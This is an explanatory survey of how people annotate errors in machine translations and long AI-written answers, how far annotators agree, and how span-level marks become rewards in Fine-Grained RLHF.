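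Another response is to give better raters more time. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators annotate eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024, including a human one. The professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes per segment and marked 4.66 errors, compared with 0.65 for WMT's ESA raters. Popov and colleagues also repeated ESA with their own staff, who were not required to be translators. The staff took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34 errors, five times as many as WMT's raters, so careful raters made a large difference even with the same protocol. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) found in *MQM Re-Annotation* that a second look also helps, mostly because it turns up errors that the first pass missed.

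The extra errors helped separate the systems. WMT's ESA scores had put seven of the eight translations in one group, with no statistically significant differences among them. The professionals' scores divided the eight into seven groups, and the staff's ESA scores divided them into six.

Popov and colleagues also replaced the two severity levels with five. Just over a quarter of the errors fell in the middle, between what raters would normally call minor and major. Counting those errors as major rather than minor would raise the number of major errors per segment from 1.74 to 2.99, so the boundary between the two levels can matter as much as the weight.

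The human translation's rank depended on the scoring method. It came first when Popov and colleagues averaged separate scores for accuracy and fluency, just ahead of the Dubformer system (83.94 against 83.87). With MQM weights, it came third, behind Dubformer and Claude 3.5. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent. They studied only one language pair, but their raters were experts who took their time, so careless rating is probably not the only reason human translators have lost their lead over machines since 2020.

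In another change, WMT planned for 2026 to have no human reference translations for many language pairs, and to encourage translators to edit machine output when producing references for the other pairs (WMT, 2026). It also added a task in which programs must identify segments that need no correction.

It is hard to decide which segments are error-free. *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper on automatic translation evaluation, counts a segment as error-free if it has an ESA score of at least 85 and no marked errors. If two people annotated the segment, their average score must be at least 85, but only one of them needs to have marked no errors. A stricter rule might leave few examples, because careful raters seldom agree that a long segment is flawless. Almaghout and colleagues compared the segments that different MQM annotators had left unmarked in the WMT 2023 data. The overlap between two annotators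 was 0.10, where 0 means they had no segments in common and 1 means they picked exactly the same ones.

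## How are errors in other long texts classified and weighted?

Annotators can check a translation against its source text, but chatbot answers and stories often have no source. They can also go wrong in more ways than translations, such as wandering off the subject, repeating themselves or leaving out part of what the reader asked for. Before asking people to mark these errors, researchers have to decide which types to count and how to handle omissions and passages with two errors at once.

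### Choosing the categories

Wu and colleagues gave annotators five labels for spans in answers based on Wikipedia passages: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, and incoherent.

CH-Wang and colleagues built their list from readers' comments. Three annotators explained in their own words what they liked and disliked in 100 answers, and the researchers grouped these explanations by recurring theme (thematic analysis). The resulting list includes reasons for liking a span, such as a useful caveat, and reasons for disliking one, such as "I just disagree with it".

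For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues had 30 crowdworkers try out draft categories on 60 paragraphs of news-style prose. The resulting scheme, Scarecrow, has ten types of problem. Two of them, "technical jargon" and "needs Google", mark text that a reader can't understand or verify without help, rather than errors. Annotators used these two most often on articles written by people.

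Some schemes cover only one kind of fault. *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) covers failures of machine-written summaries of books and films to hold together as stories. Four of its seven error types concern the story, such as an abrupt change of scene or a character who appears without introduction, and the other three concern the language. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts mark hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, in 4,000 Arabic answers about Islam, history, science and geography.

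| Scheme | Categories | Two faults in one place | Missing material | Severity of a span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 5 faults | One label, by order of precedence | Recorded as sentences in the source passages | None |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 20 reasons for liking, 19 for disliking | Several reasons per span, and spans may overlap | Reasons such as a lack of depth | None |
| Dou and colleagues (Scarecrow) | 10 problems | One type per span, but spans may overlap | Only missing words, as grammar errors | 3 levels |
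| Goyal and colleagues (SNaC) | 7 faults | One type per mark, with as many marks as needed | Marked where the reader notices a gap | None |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | 5 broad types, 22 specific ones | A separate span for each independent error | Less detail is acceptable | None |

A long list of error categories gives more detail, but some categories may rarely apply. In the data from Wu and colleagues, only about 1% of the errors were incoherent text. For training, they combined the five labels into two groups, depending on whether an annotator needs the source passages to spot the error.

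Combining categories also lets researchers pool data from different projects. For *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) converted the labels in six datasets to either hallucinated or not hallucinated. In one of them, FaithBench, annotators had sorted spans into questionable, benign and unwanted, so the conversion discards part of their judgement about which errors matter. The datasets still aren't comparable, because annotators marked 3% of the words in one set of summaries and 46.6% in another. Huang and Lane think likely reasons are differences in the annotation guidelines and in the models that wrote the summaries.

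### When a passage is both irrelevant and false

Under the instructions from Wu and colleagues, annotators give each span only one label, the first that fits in this order: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent, unverifiable, incoherent. If the Moon answer had ended by saying that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1968, that clause would be both false and irrelevant to a question about phases and eclipses. The annotator would label it irrelevant without having to look up the date.

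This saves time, and deleting the clause would fix both faults, but the data understate how often the model says false things. For example, if 40 of 100 sentences are irrelevant, and a quarter of both the relevant and the irrelevant sentences are false, annotators label only the 15 relevant ones as false. If the other 85 sentences count as true, a factuality model is trained to treat 10 false sentences as true.

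Wu and colleagues avoided this by leaving some sentences out when they trained their factuality model. A sentence with a marked factual error counted as "has error", even if another part of it was irrelevant, and a sentence with no marks counted as "no error". Sentences marked only for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence had no effect on training. This left 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without. They made a similar exclusion when comparing the factual error rates of their finished systems.

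In the imaginary data, the exclusion leaves 15 false sentences out of 60, the correct rate of 25%. The rate would be too low if irrelevant sentences were false more often than relevant ones. If half of the irrelevant sentences were false, the true rate would be 35%, but the remaining sentences would still give 25%. The exclusion may also wrongly teach the model to treat a digression as a sign of falsehood, because the only sentences with irrelevant parts left in the training data also contain a factual error.

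Of the spans that annotators marked, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% were factual errors. Annotators looked for factual errors only in the text left after marking the other problems, so these shares don't show how common factual errors were relative to the rest. Wu and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the labelled factual errors were in direct answers to the question rather than in background information. The precedence rule could explain some of that pattern, since background is more likely to be marked irrelevant and therefore not checked for factual errors.

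Other schemes let annotators record both faults. An annotator working for CH-Wang and colleagues could tick "off-topic" and "factually wrong" for the same span, and Scarecrow annotators could mark two overlapping spans. Annotators then have to decide how thorough to be. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, let professional copy-editors attach several labels to a span. In a trial round, most disagreements were about terminology and whether to label every feature or only the most obvious ones. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which classifies errors in the working of AI research agents, avoids that problem by labeling each faulty span with exactly one primary fault.

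Bekhouche and colleagues' rules can distort the data in the opposite direction. If a whole answer is irrelevant or unusable, the annotator marks all of it as a hallucination, because no shorter span would represent the failure. An off-topic answer therefore counts as hallucinated even if every statement in it is true. A model trained on these labels would learn to treat the same digression differently from a model trained on Wu and colleagues' labels.

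### Marking what is good

Most schemes record only faults. Marking good passages as well could show a model what to keep, and would distinguish text the annotator approved of from text they only skimmed. CH-Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to let positive and negative marks overlap, for instance when they liked a point but not its wording.

Annotators marked 1,303 disliked spans but only 145 liked spans in 277 responses, or about one like for every two responses. The responses came from a small model answering deliberately difficult questions, so there may not have been much to like. People may also find it easier to point to a fault than to a sentence that works. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite only the disliked spans, and they suggest testing whether annotators could skip marking liked spans.

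### Recording what is missing

Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the source sentences that an answer should have used. For the Moon answer, that could be a sentence about the tilt of the Moon's orbit.

Annotators also classified missing information as part of the answer itself, major background that helps the reader understand the answer, or minor background that is slightly off the subject. They judged 75% of the answers incomplete. Of the source sentences they recorded, 31% contained part of the answer, 42% major background and 27% minor background. These labels work much like severity levels, which the marked spans did not have.

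This method needs a standard of completeness. Annotators expected a response to include every answer found in the passages, but they expected background information only if it also appeared in a human-written reference response. For an open-ended report, someone would first have to decide what a complete report contains.

Goyal and colleagues instead had annotators mark the place where a reader notices that something is missing. One summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* mentions "Mr. Lorry" without saying who he is, so the annotator marks his name. This method requires no list of expected content, but it catches an omission only when something in the summary shows that content is missing. If the summary had left out Mr. Lorry altogether, a reader who didn't know the book wouldn't notice the omission.

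CH-Wang and colleagues included "one-sided", "generic or incomplete" and "lacks depth" among the reasons for a dislike. Annotators could attach these to a span or give reasons for disliking the whole response. Such a mark shows where the reader wanted more, but not necessarily what to add.

### Splitting a text into facts

Atomic-claim checking is an alternative to marking spans. It splits a text into short statements of one fact each, checks each statement against a reference, and calculates the share that the reference supports. FActScore, a method from 2023, labels each statement as supported or unsupported. Each statement must make sense on its own, so "The cycle takes about 35 days" would be rewritten as "The Moon's cycle of phases takes about 35 days".

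The score depends on how finely the text is split. In the original Moon answer, only the 35-day figure is false. Treating each sentence as one claim gives 5 supported claims out of 6, or 83%. But sentence 6 contains three claims: that the full moon comes halfway through the cycle, that Armstrong walked on the Moon, and that he did so in 1969. Sentences 1 and 4 each contain two. Counting these claims separately gives 9 supported out of 10, or 90%.

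Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn against directly comparing scores from methods that split text differently. Methods also differ in which statements they consider checkable, and leaving out opinions or vague remarks changes the total. A low score can come from false statements in the text or from mistakes in extracting statements from it. Belikova and Rykov suggest converting the results to a verdict on each sentence, which makes methods easier to compare but locates errors less precisely.

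A person marking spans can overlook a confident error in the middle of a long answer. This should be harder with claim checking, which examines every extracted statement. But the extracted statements are not passages of the original text, so a further step is needed to locate each error. For HalluEntity, a dataset of machine-written biographies that Huang and Lane describe, researchers checked atomic facts against Wikipedia and then linked the results to the names and other entities in the text.

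The share of supported claims also doesn't measure relevance or completeness. Leaving out eclipses doesn't lower the Moon answer's score, and the irrelevant clause about Armstrong raises it from 7 out of 8 claims (87.5%) to 9 out of 10 (90%).

### Who decides how serious an error is

In translation, annotators give each error a severity level, and researchers decide how many points to deduct for each level. There is less agreement about severity for other texts, and most schemes in the table leave it out. Goyal and colleagues consider severity subjective and dependent on how people will use the text, so they don't combine their error types into one score.

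Dou and colleagues let crowdworkers rate each error at one of three severity levels. In their training examples, calling a man "she" is level 1, and writing "emoticons" where "emotions" makes sense is level 2. Level 3 is for text that is very difficult to understand. These levels mostly measure how much an error disrupts reading, so a wrong year in a fluent sentence could get level 1 even though it misleads the reader.

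*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) grades hallucinations in answers about a set of documents by how far they depart from the truth. Questionable details added to correct information were mild, plausible falsehoods were moderate, and complete fabrications were alarming. Only one author did the grading, so we can't tell whether other people would have assigned the same grades.

Severity levels made little difference when Dou and colleagues compared language models. They first measured the share of each text that annotators had marked, then multiplied the length of each marked span by its severity level, so five marked words at level 3 counted as 15. This weighting left the order of the models unchanged and mainly made the estimates less certain. A steeper scale might have changed more, because a level 3 error counted only three times as much as a level 1 error, whereas a major translation error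 usually counts five times as much as a minor one. Ignoring span length did change the order of the models for several types of error.

Severity may be more useful for discarding trivial marks. Dou and colleagues removed level 1 grammar errors from their main analyses because annotators varied so much in marking them. Wu and colleagues had no severity levels, but when training their relevance model, they dropped marked spans of fewer than five words, which they thought mostly came from unusually strict annotators.

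### Whether the weights match what readers mind

Dou and colleagues tested how severity affected the ranking of models, but not whether it predicted readers' opinions of a text. Studies that compare types of error with overall ratings give some indirect evidence about this. Goyal and colleagues compared the number of errors in summaries with crowdworkers' 1-to-5 coherence ratings. The correlation was −0.34 for language errors, −0.26 for story errors, and almost zero for abrupt scene changes, although these were one of the clearest differences between machine-written and human summaries. The raters agreed so little about coherence that no count of errors could have predicted their ratings well.

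Shaib and colleagues had copy-editors judge whether a text was "slop", meaning low-quality writing of the kind people associate with AI, before they marked any spans, which kept the marking from influencing the verdict. The verdicts were related to problems of relevance and coherence, but more strongly in some kinds of text than others, with differences between news articles and answers to questions. Weights fitted to one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another.

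Researchers can also work out weights from readers' scores. Hosking and colleagues did something similar, estimating how much each of ten error types lowered the overall score of a chatbot's response. Six had an effect, and the other four occurred in less than 1% of responses. Refusals lowered the score far more than factual errors did.

As severity weights, those numbers would reflect how much errors bother readers, but they would be a poor guide to which errors mislead them. For example, a reader who doesn't know that the Moon's cycle takes 29.5 days has no reason to be bothered by a claim that it takes 35.

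## How far do annotators agree on spans and steps?

A label on a span or step is useful for training only if it depends more on the text than on the annotator. To check this, researchers have two or more people label the same outputs independently and measure how well their labels match (inter-annotator agreement). The same labels can show excellent agreement on one measure and poor agreement on another.

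### Measuring overlap between spans

Under exact match, two annotators agree only if they mark the same characters. The annotators of *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of fake news, agreed much less by this standard than when any overlap counted as a match. They mostly noticed the same false statements but marked different boundaries.

Character-level F1 gives partial credit. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of characters that two annotators marked, then

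$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical marks. In the Moon answer, the false sentence is "The cycle from one new moon to the next takes about 35 days." Suppose one annotator marks "35 days" (7 characters, counting the space) and another marks "about 35 days" (13 characters). They share 7 characters, so F1 is 14/20, or 0.70.

| First annotator marks | Second annotator marks | Exact match | Character F1 | Same label for the sentence |
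|---|---|---|---|---|
| "35 days" | "about 35 days" | No | 0.70 | Yes |
| "35 days" | The whole sentence (60 characters) | No | 0.21 | Yes |
| "35 days" | Nothing | No | 0 | No |

A low F1 between two annotators' spans can mean that they found different errors, or that they found the same error and one marked more text. Comparing labels for whole sentences avoids disagreement over span boundaries, but it counts two people as agreeing when they object to different things in the same sentence.

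### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5 of 100 sentences as false, and only one sentence is marked by both. They agree on 92 sentences, the one they both marked and the 91 that neither marked. Two people each marking five sentences at random would agree on 90.5 on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

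$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the example, it is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16. If each annotator had marked half the sentences, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84, so kappas from texts with very different error rates are hard to compare.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with missing labels and with numerical scores, where 80 against 85 is a smaller disagreement than 80 against 20. Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.667 as too low even for tentative conclusions, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, notes that such cut-offs are not universally accepted.

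Kappa needs a fixed list of items to label, which sentences and steps provide but free spans don't. A 100-word answer contains 5,050 possible spans, and annotators leave nearly all of them unmarked. *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) rejects kappa for spans because nobody knows how many unmarked spans to count. Researchers can treat each character as an item instead, but then the unmarked characters raise the percentage agreement, as *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) points out.

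The gamma measure was designed for free spans. It pairs up the annotators' spans in the way that fits best and adds up the differences in position and category, a total called the disorder. *Seshat* (2020), a paper on an annotation tool, gives the formula as

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\delta_e}$$

where $\delta$ is the disorder and $\delta_e$ is the disorder expected by chance. A low gamma doesn't show whether annotators disagreed about boundaries or about categories. Gamma is also undefined when one annotator marks nothing, so researchers have to skip those examples, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). That removes cases where one person saw an error and the other saw none. James adds that neither F1 nor gamma has a standard scale for what counts as good.

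### Whether there is an error, and where

People often agree that a text has a certain fault but disagree about which words contain it. For *BAIT* (2026), two annotators searched 50 news articles for nine kinds of wording that might trigger a cognitive bias. Of the nine, hindsight bias had the highest agreement on whether an article contained it (kappa 0.63) and the lowest on where it appeared (F1 0.33).

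Totals can hide even more disagreement. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three annotators marked errors in machine-written text. Alpha was 0.37 for individual tokens but 0.90 for the number of errors per system. Two annotators who each mark ten errors have identical counts, even if the errors are different.

Wu and colleagues found the same contrast when two workers annotated each of 300 answers. The workers seldom agreed on exact boundaries, so Wu and colleagues used larger units for training, judging relevance, repetition and coherence for each sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons), factual errors for each sentence, and completeness for the whole answer.

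| Question | Agreement | Share with the fault | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sub-sentence irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| Does this sentence have a factual error? | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Is this answer incomplete? | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

The kappas are estimates from the published label counts. In the training data, 7,379 sub-sentences had a fault and 8,059 didn't. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 50.1% of the time, so 83% agreement gives a kappa of 0.66. The counts for factual errors were 1,600 and 3,411. Completeness has higher percentage agreement than relevance but a lower kappa, because most answers were incomplete, which made chance agreement high.

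These estimates are rough because the counts come from the filtered training data, not from the 300 answers. If only 20% of all sentences had factual errors, 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.75 instead of 0.82.

The workers also had advantages that other annotators may lack. Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 qualification tests, and gave them the source passages and a human-written answer. With the passages, the workers could find factual errors largely by comparing two texts.

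### Is an unmarked span a disagreement?

CH-Wang and colleagues had all their annotators label the same 100 items. The annotators agreed moderately on which of two responses was better (Fleiss's kappa 0.47), but hardly at all on exact spans or the reasons for marking them. They had 39 reasons to choose from, many of them matters of taste. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on span boundaries.

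CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the annotators were not necessarily disagreeing, because they were free to leave out points they would have accepted if asked. For example, suppose a response has 20 flaws that everyone would accept, and each annotator marks five at random. Two annotators will share 1.25 marks on average, which gives an F1 of only 0.25. But agreement could be just as low if the marks reflected only personal taste. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to show annotators each other's marks.

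Riley and colleagues did this with professional translators using MQM. Each translator reviewed existing marks without knowing where they came from, and could keep, change or delete them, or add new ones. The ranges below cover Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translation.

| Whose marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added per 100 existing marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41 |
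| Another translator's | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59 |
| An automatic system's | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202 |

When translators marked errors independently, their marks had a character F1 of only 0.31 to 0.35, but when they reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted at most a quarter of them. Most of the differences were therefore omissions, as CH-Wang and colleagues suggest. When translators reviewed their own marks, they added 30 to 41 for every 100, so even professionals miss many errors that they recognize on a second look.

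Some of this apparent agreement was deference. Riley and colleagues planted false "major" errors on random words that no translator had marked. Reviewers deleted 82% of them in Chinese to English and 71% in English to German, and left 13% and 25% unchanged. One reviewer left 79% unchanged. If reviewers deleted other translators' marks they disagreed with at the same rates, they disagreed with about 30% of those marks in both language pairs. The true figure is probably higher, because a random mark is easier to reject than a debatable one.

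The result may not carry over to the readers in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues. The translators were checking translations against a source text for errors, while the readers were also recording their tastes. The readers probably left out more, but probably also had more real disagreements.

Annotators' omissions matter most when a training method treats unmarked text as correct. For the factuality model of Wu and colleagues, an error an annotator missed became an example of good text. In the rewrites CH-Wang and colleagues used, a missed flaw usually stayed in both the old and new versions.

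### Agreement on reasoning steps

Steps have fixed boundaries, but people can still disagree about which step is wrong. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked raters to find the first major mistake in solutions to primary-school problems. On the training problems, raters agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. When raters judged whether solutions with a correct final answer contained any reasoning mistake, they agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34.

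The kappas differ because chance agreement was about 6% in the training data and about 80% for the solutions with correct answers, most of which contained no mistake. If both raters objected equally often, the figures imply that each objected to about 11% of these solutions. They also imply that when one rater objected, the other usually didn't. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer can be subtle. Some objections were trivial, such as one annotator's rejection of a solution because it had a blank step before the final answer.

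The training figure is also somewhat too high, because the researchers removed 4 of the 21 raters for agreeing with others less than 75% of the time, then measured agreement on the same problems.

Disagreement between annotators affects how good a model appears to be. Uesato and colleagues measured trace error, the share of solutions with correct answers that contain a mistaken step. For one model, trace error was 0.5% if both raters had to object and 6.5% if one objection was enough, which is 1 flawed solution or 13 out of 200. Another model's range was 0.6% to 8.3%, so we can't tell which of the two was better. Both were better under either rule than the worst model, which ranged from 7.9% to 31.7%.

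Annotators disagree more on harder problems, even when they have doctoral-level mathematical expertise. For *PROCESSBENCH* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, who used a reference solution to look for the first error. If the three disagreed, a fourth expert labelled the solution, then a fifth if needed, until three labels matched.

| Source of problems | First three agreed: flawed solutions | First three agreed: correct solutions |
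|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the columns is unavoidable, because experts had to agree on where the error was in a flawed solution, but only had to agree that a correct solution had no error.

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. The percentages above cover only the remaining solutions. The first three experts agreed on roughly 46% of all solutions, including the discarded ones. Discarding solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes a model's benchmark score weak evidence of how well it judges disputed steps.

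For *LSR-BEN* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues collected labels for scientific and logical reasoning. When the three annotators disagreed, they had up to two rounds to read each other's labels and reasons and revise their own. About 15% of the solutions were still unusable. Among the rest, all three annotators agreed on 72% to 92%, depending on the field. These figures appear to have been measured after the discussions, so they partly reflect annotators persuading each other.

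People can also agree well when they label the steps of AI agents. Two experts who labelled the steps of tool-using agents for *AgentProcessBench* (2026) agreed 89.1% of the time (kappa 0.767). In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether an agent's actions on a computer served the user's task, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.84. Another annotator had first removed uninformative actions, such as waiting or clicking on empty space.

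### How language models compare with human annotators

Almaghout and colleagues compared four language models with human translation annotators. The table gives F1 scores, counting two spans as a match if they overlap by at least one character. For the major and minor error scores, the spans must also have the same severity.

| Data | Errors | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
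| WMT 2023, MQM | All | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| | Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| | Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| WMT 2025, ESA | All | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| | Major | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| | Minor | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |

The best models nearly matched people on major errors under MQM, but did much worse on minor ones. Human annotators didn't agree very well with each other either, and their alpha for scores was below 0.667 for nearly every language pair. The gap between models and people may be smaller now, because newer models have overtaken Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were among the four tested, and two of the four ran with reasoning switched off.

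Models did better when they only had to give a score. On the ESA data, Gemini agreed with people on scores significantly more than people agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, and significantly less in 20. The difference was not significant in the other 16.

High agreement can have a simple cause. For English to Egyptian Arabic translation, alpha between annotators was above 0.90 because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic and the annotators gave them zero. The models were instructed to do the same but scored these translations highly.

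Comparing human annotations with a model's can also expose bad human data. In English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translation, two rounds of human annotation agreed with each other at about chance level or worse. Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other, which led Almaghout and colleagues to suspect that one round was faulty.

### Ways to get more reliable labels

Larger units, like those Wu and colleagues used, remove disagreements about boundaries but not about content. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), converting free spans to whole sentences raised a partial-overlap score for three of five labels, but alpha hardly changed. Steps also need to be similar in size. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the solutions again because some had many tiny steps and others had long paragraphs that combined several steps.

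Qualification tests screen out people who lack the skill or don't take enough care. Uesato and colleagues required candidates to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers agreed, and accepted 21 of 91 candidates. Such a test works well for arithmetic, but for matters of taste it would select people who share the researchers' preferences.

Duplicate labels help researchers find unreliable raters, even when they cover only part of the data. Uesato and colleagues duplicated 20% of their training problems. When two annotators mark the same output, researchers have to decide how to combine the marks. If each annotator independently catches 60% of the errors, keeping every mark catches 84% of them but also keeps both annotators' false alarms. Keeping only the marks they share removes most false alarms but catches just 36% of the errors.

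A second pass recovers some of the missed errors. When Riley and colleagues compared reviewed marks from separate groups of translators, character F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. Agreement also generally improved when translators started from an automatic system's marks, which took 2% to 12% less time than marking from scratch.

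## How do marked spans become rewards?

A highlighted phrase shows where a fault is, but a training algorithm needs numbers or comparisons. Wu and colleagues turned annotators' marks into numerical rewards for parts of an answer. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model use the marks to improve answers, then trained it to prefer the improved versions.

### A reward model for each aspect

Wu and colleagues' method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses three reward models: one for the relevance of each sub-sentence, one for the factual accuracy of each sentence and one for the completeness of the whole answer. For relevance and accuracy, a segment gets the label "has error" if a span marked for that kind of error overlaps it.

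The relevance and factuality models take the whole answer as input, with a separator before each segment. At each separator, the model predicts whether the next segment contains an error. A prediction of "no error" becomes a reward of +1 and "has error" becomes −1, regardless of the model's confidence. The completeness model outputs a score with no fixed range and is trained on 6,821 pairs of answers in which one is more complete than the other.

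These models made many mistakes. On new answers, the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. For comparison, always answering "no error" would have been correct for about 68% of the sentences in the factuality training data. Most of the relevance model's errors were on background information, and most of the factuality model's were on sentences that reworded the source passages instead of copying them.

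### Placing the rewards in the text

Fine-Grained RLHF gives each token $t$ the reward

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$ of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. $T_j^k$ is the last token of the segment. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each score arrives when its segment ends. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the token $a_t$.

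Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the policy answers the earlier question about the Moon's phases and eclipses with three sentences:

1. The Moon reflects sunlight, and we see more or less of its lit half as it circles the Earth.
2. The cycle takes about 35 days.
3. The full moon comes halfway through, and Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1969.

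If the reward models catch every fault, and the completeness model gives −0.6 because eclipses are missing, the rewards before the drift penalty are:

| Last words of the segment | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reflects sunlight" | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| "circles the Earth" | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| "about 35 days" | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| "halfway through" | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
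| "in 1969" | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.18 | +0.02 |

The total is 1.22. A reward model trained on overall preferences would give only one number, at the end of the answer. In this example, correcting "35" to "29.5" raises the second sentence's reward from −0.2 to +0.8, and deleting the clause about Armstrong adds 0.3. Any further true and relevant sentence adds at least 0.8, which favours longer answers.

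The drift penalty applies to every token. With $\beta = 0.3$, if a token's probability rises from 0.3 under the starting model to 0.6 under the current policy, its penalty is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then passes the rewards back to earlier tokens. A second network, the value model, predicts how much reward is still to come. When the actual reward exceeds the prediction, the preceding tokens become more likely, and the effect fades with distance. Wu and colleagues used a factor of 0.95 per token, so (without further discounting) a difference between actual and predicted reward counts for about 36% of its value 20 tokens earlier. The penalty for the false sentence therefore mostly affects the words just before the point where the penalty is applied.

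### Results for long answers

The policy was T5-large, a small language model by current standards, which answered questions using supplied Wikipedia passages. Wu and colleagues first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers, then trained the reward models on 2,835 annotated examples. For comparison, they had the same annotators rank four answers to each question and trained a second policy on those preferences.

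| Policy | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Trained on preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

The scores in the table come from the same reward models that trained the Fine-Grained RLHF policy, so they are biased in its favour. But human annotators also judged 200 test questions, and they ranked the two trained policies in the same order as the table on all three aspects. Compared with the starting model, preference training reduced factual errors but produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. On completeness, annotators preferred Fine-Grained RLHF in 19.5% of cases and preference training in 9.5%, with ties in the rest.

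The annotators also compared overall quality, which the preference-trained policy had learned to maximize. They preferred Fine-Grained RLHF in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained policy in 24.5%, and called the other 45% ties. On 200 questions, that is 61 wins against 49, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap for completeness, 39 wins against 19, is less likely to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the method reduces the faults it targets than that readers prefer its answers.

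Fine-Grained RLHF differs from preference training in that it scores aspects separately, places rewards inside the text and uses labels that are easier to learn. Any of these differences could account for the gains. An experiment on toxic language used only one aspect, so it better isolates the effect of where the reward is placed.

### When relevance and completeness compete

The weights affect what kind of answer the policy learns to write. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4, the average answer length fell from 99 to 75. The share of relevant sub-sentences rose from 51.3% to 63.7%, but the share of factually correct sentences fell from 81.6% to 76.0%, and the completeness score fell from 0.14 to −0.23. Lowering the weight to 0.2 had the opposite effects, and the average length rose to 110.

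Raising the relevance weight lowers completeness because background material can help answer a question and still count as irrelevant. It can also lower factuality, because it discourages the policy from copying background out of the passages, and copied sentences are usually true. For example, if one sentence in three is false, adding three true copied sentences raises the share of correct sentences from 67% to 83% without fixing the error.

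Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time and measured the results on a separate set of questions:

| Reward models used | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
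| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

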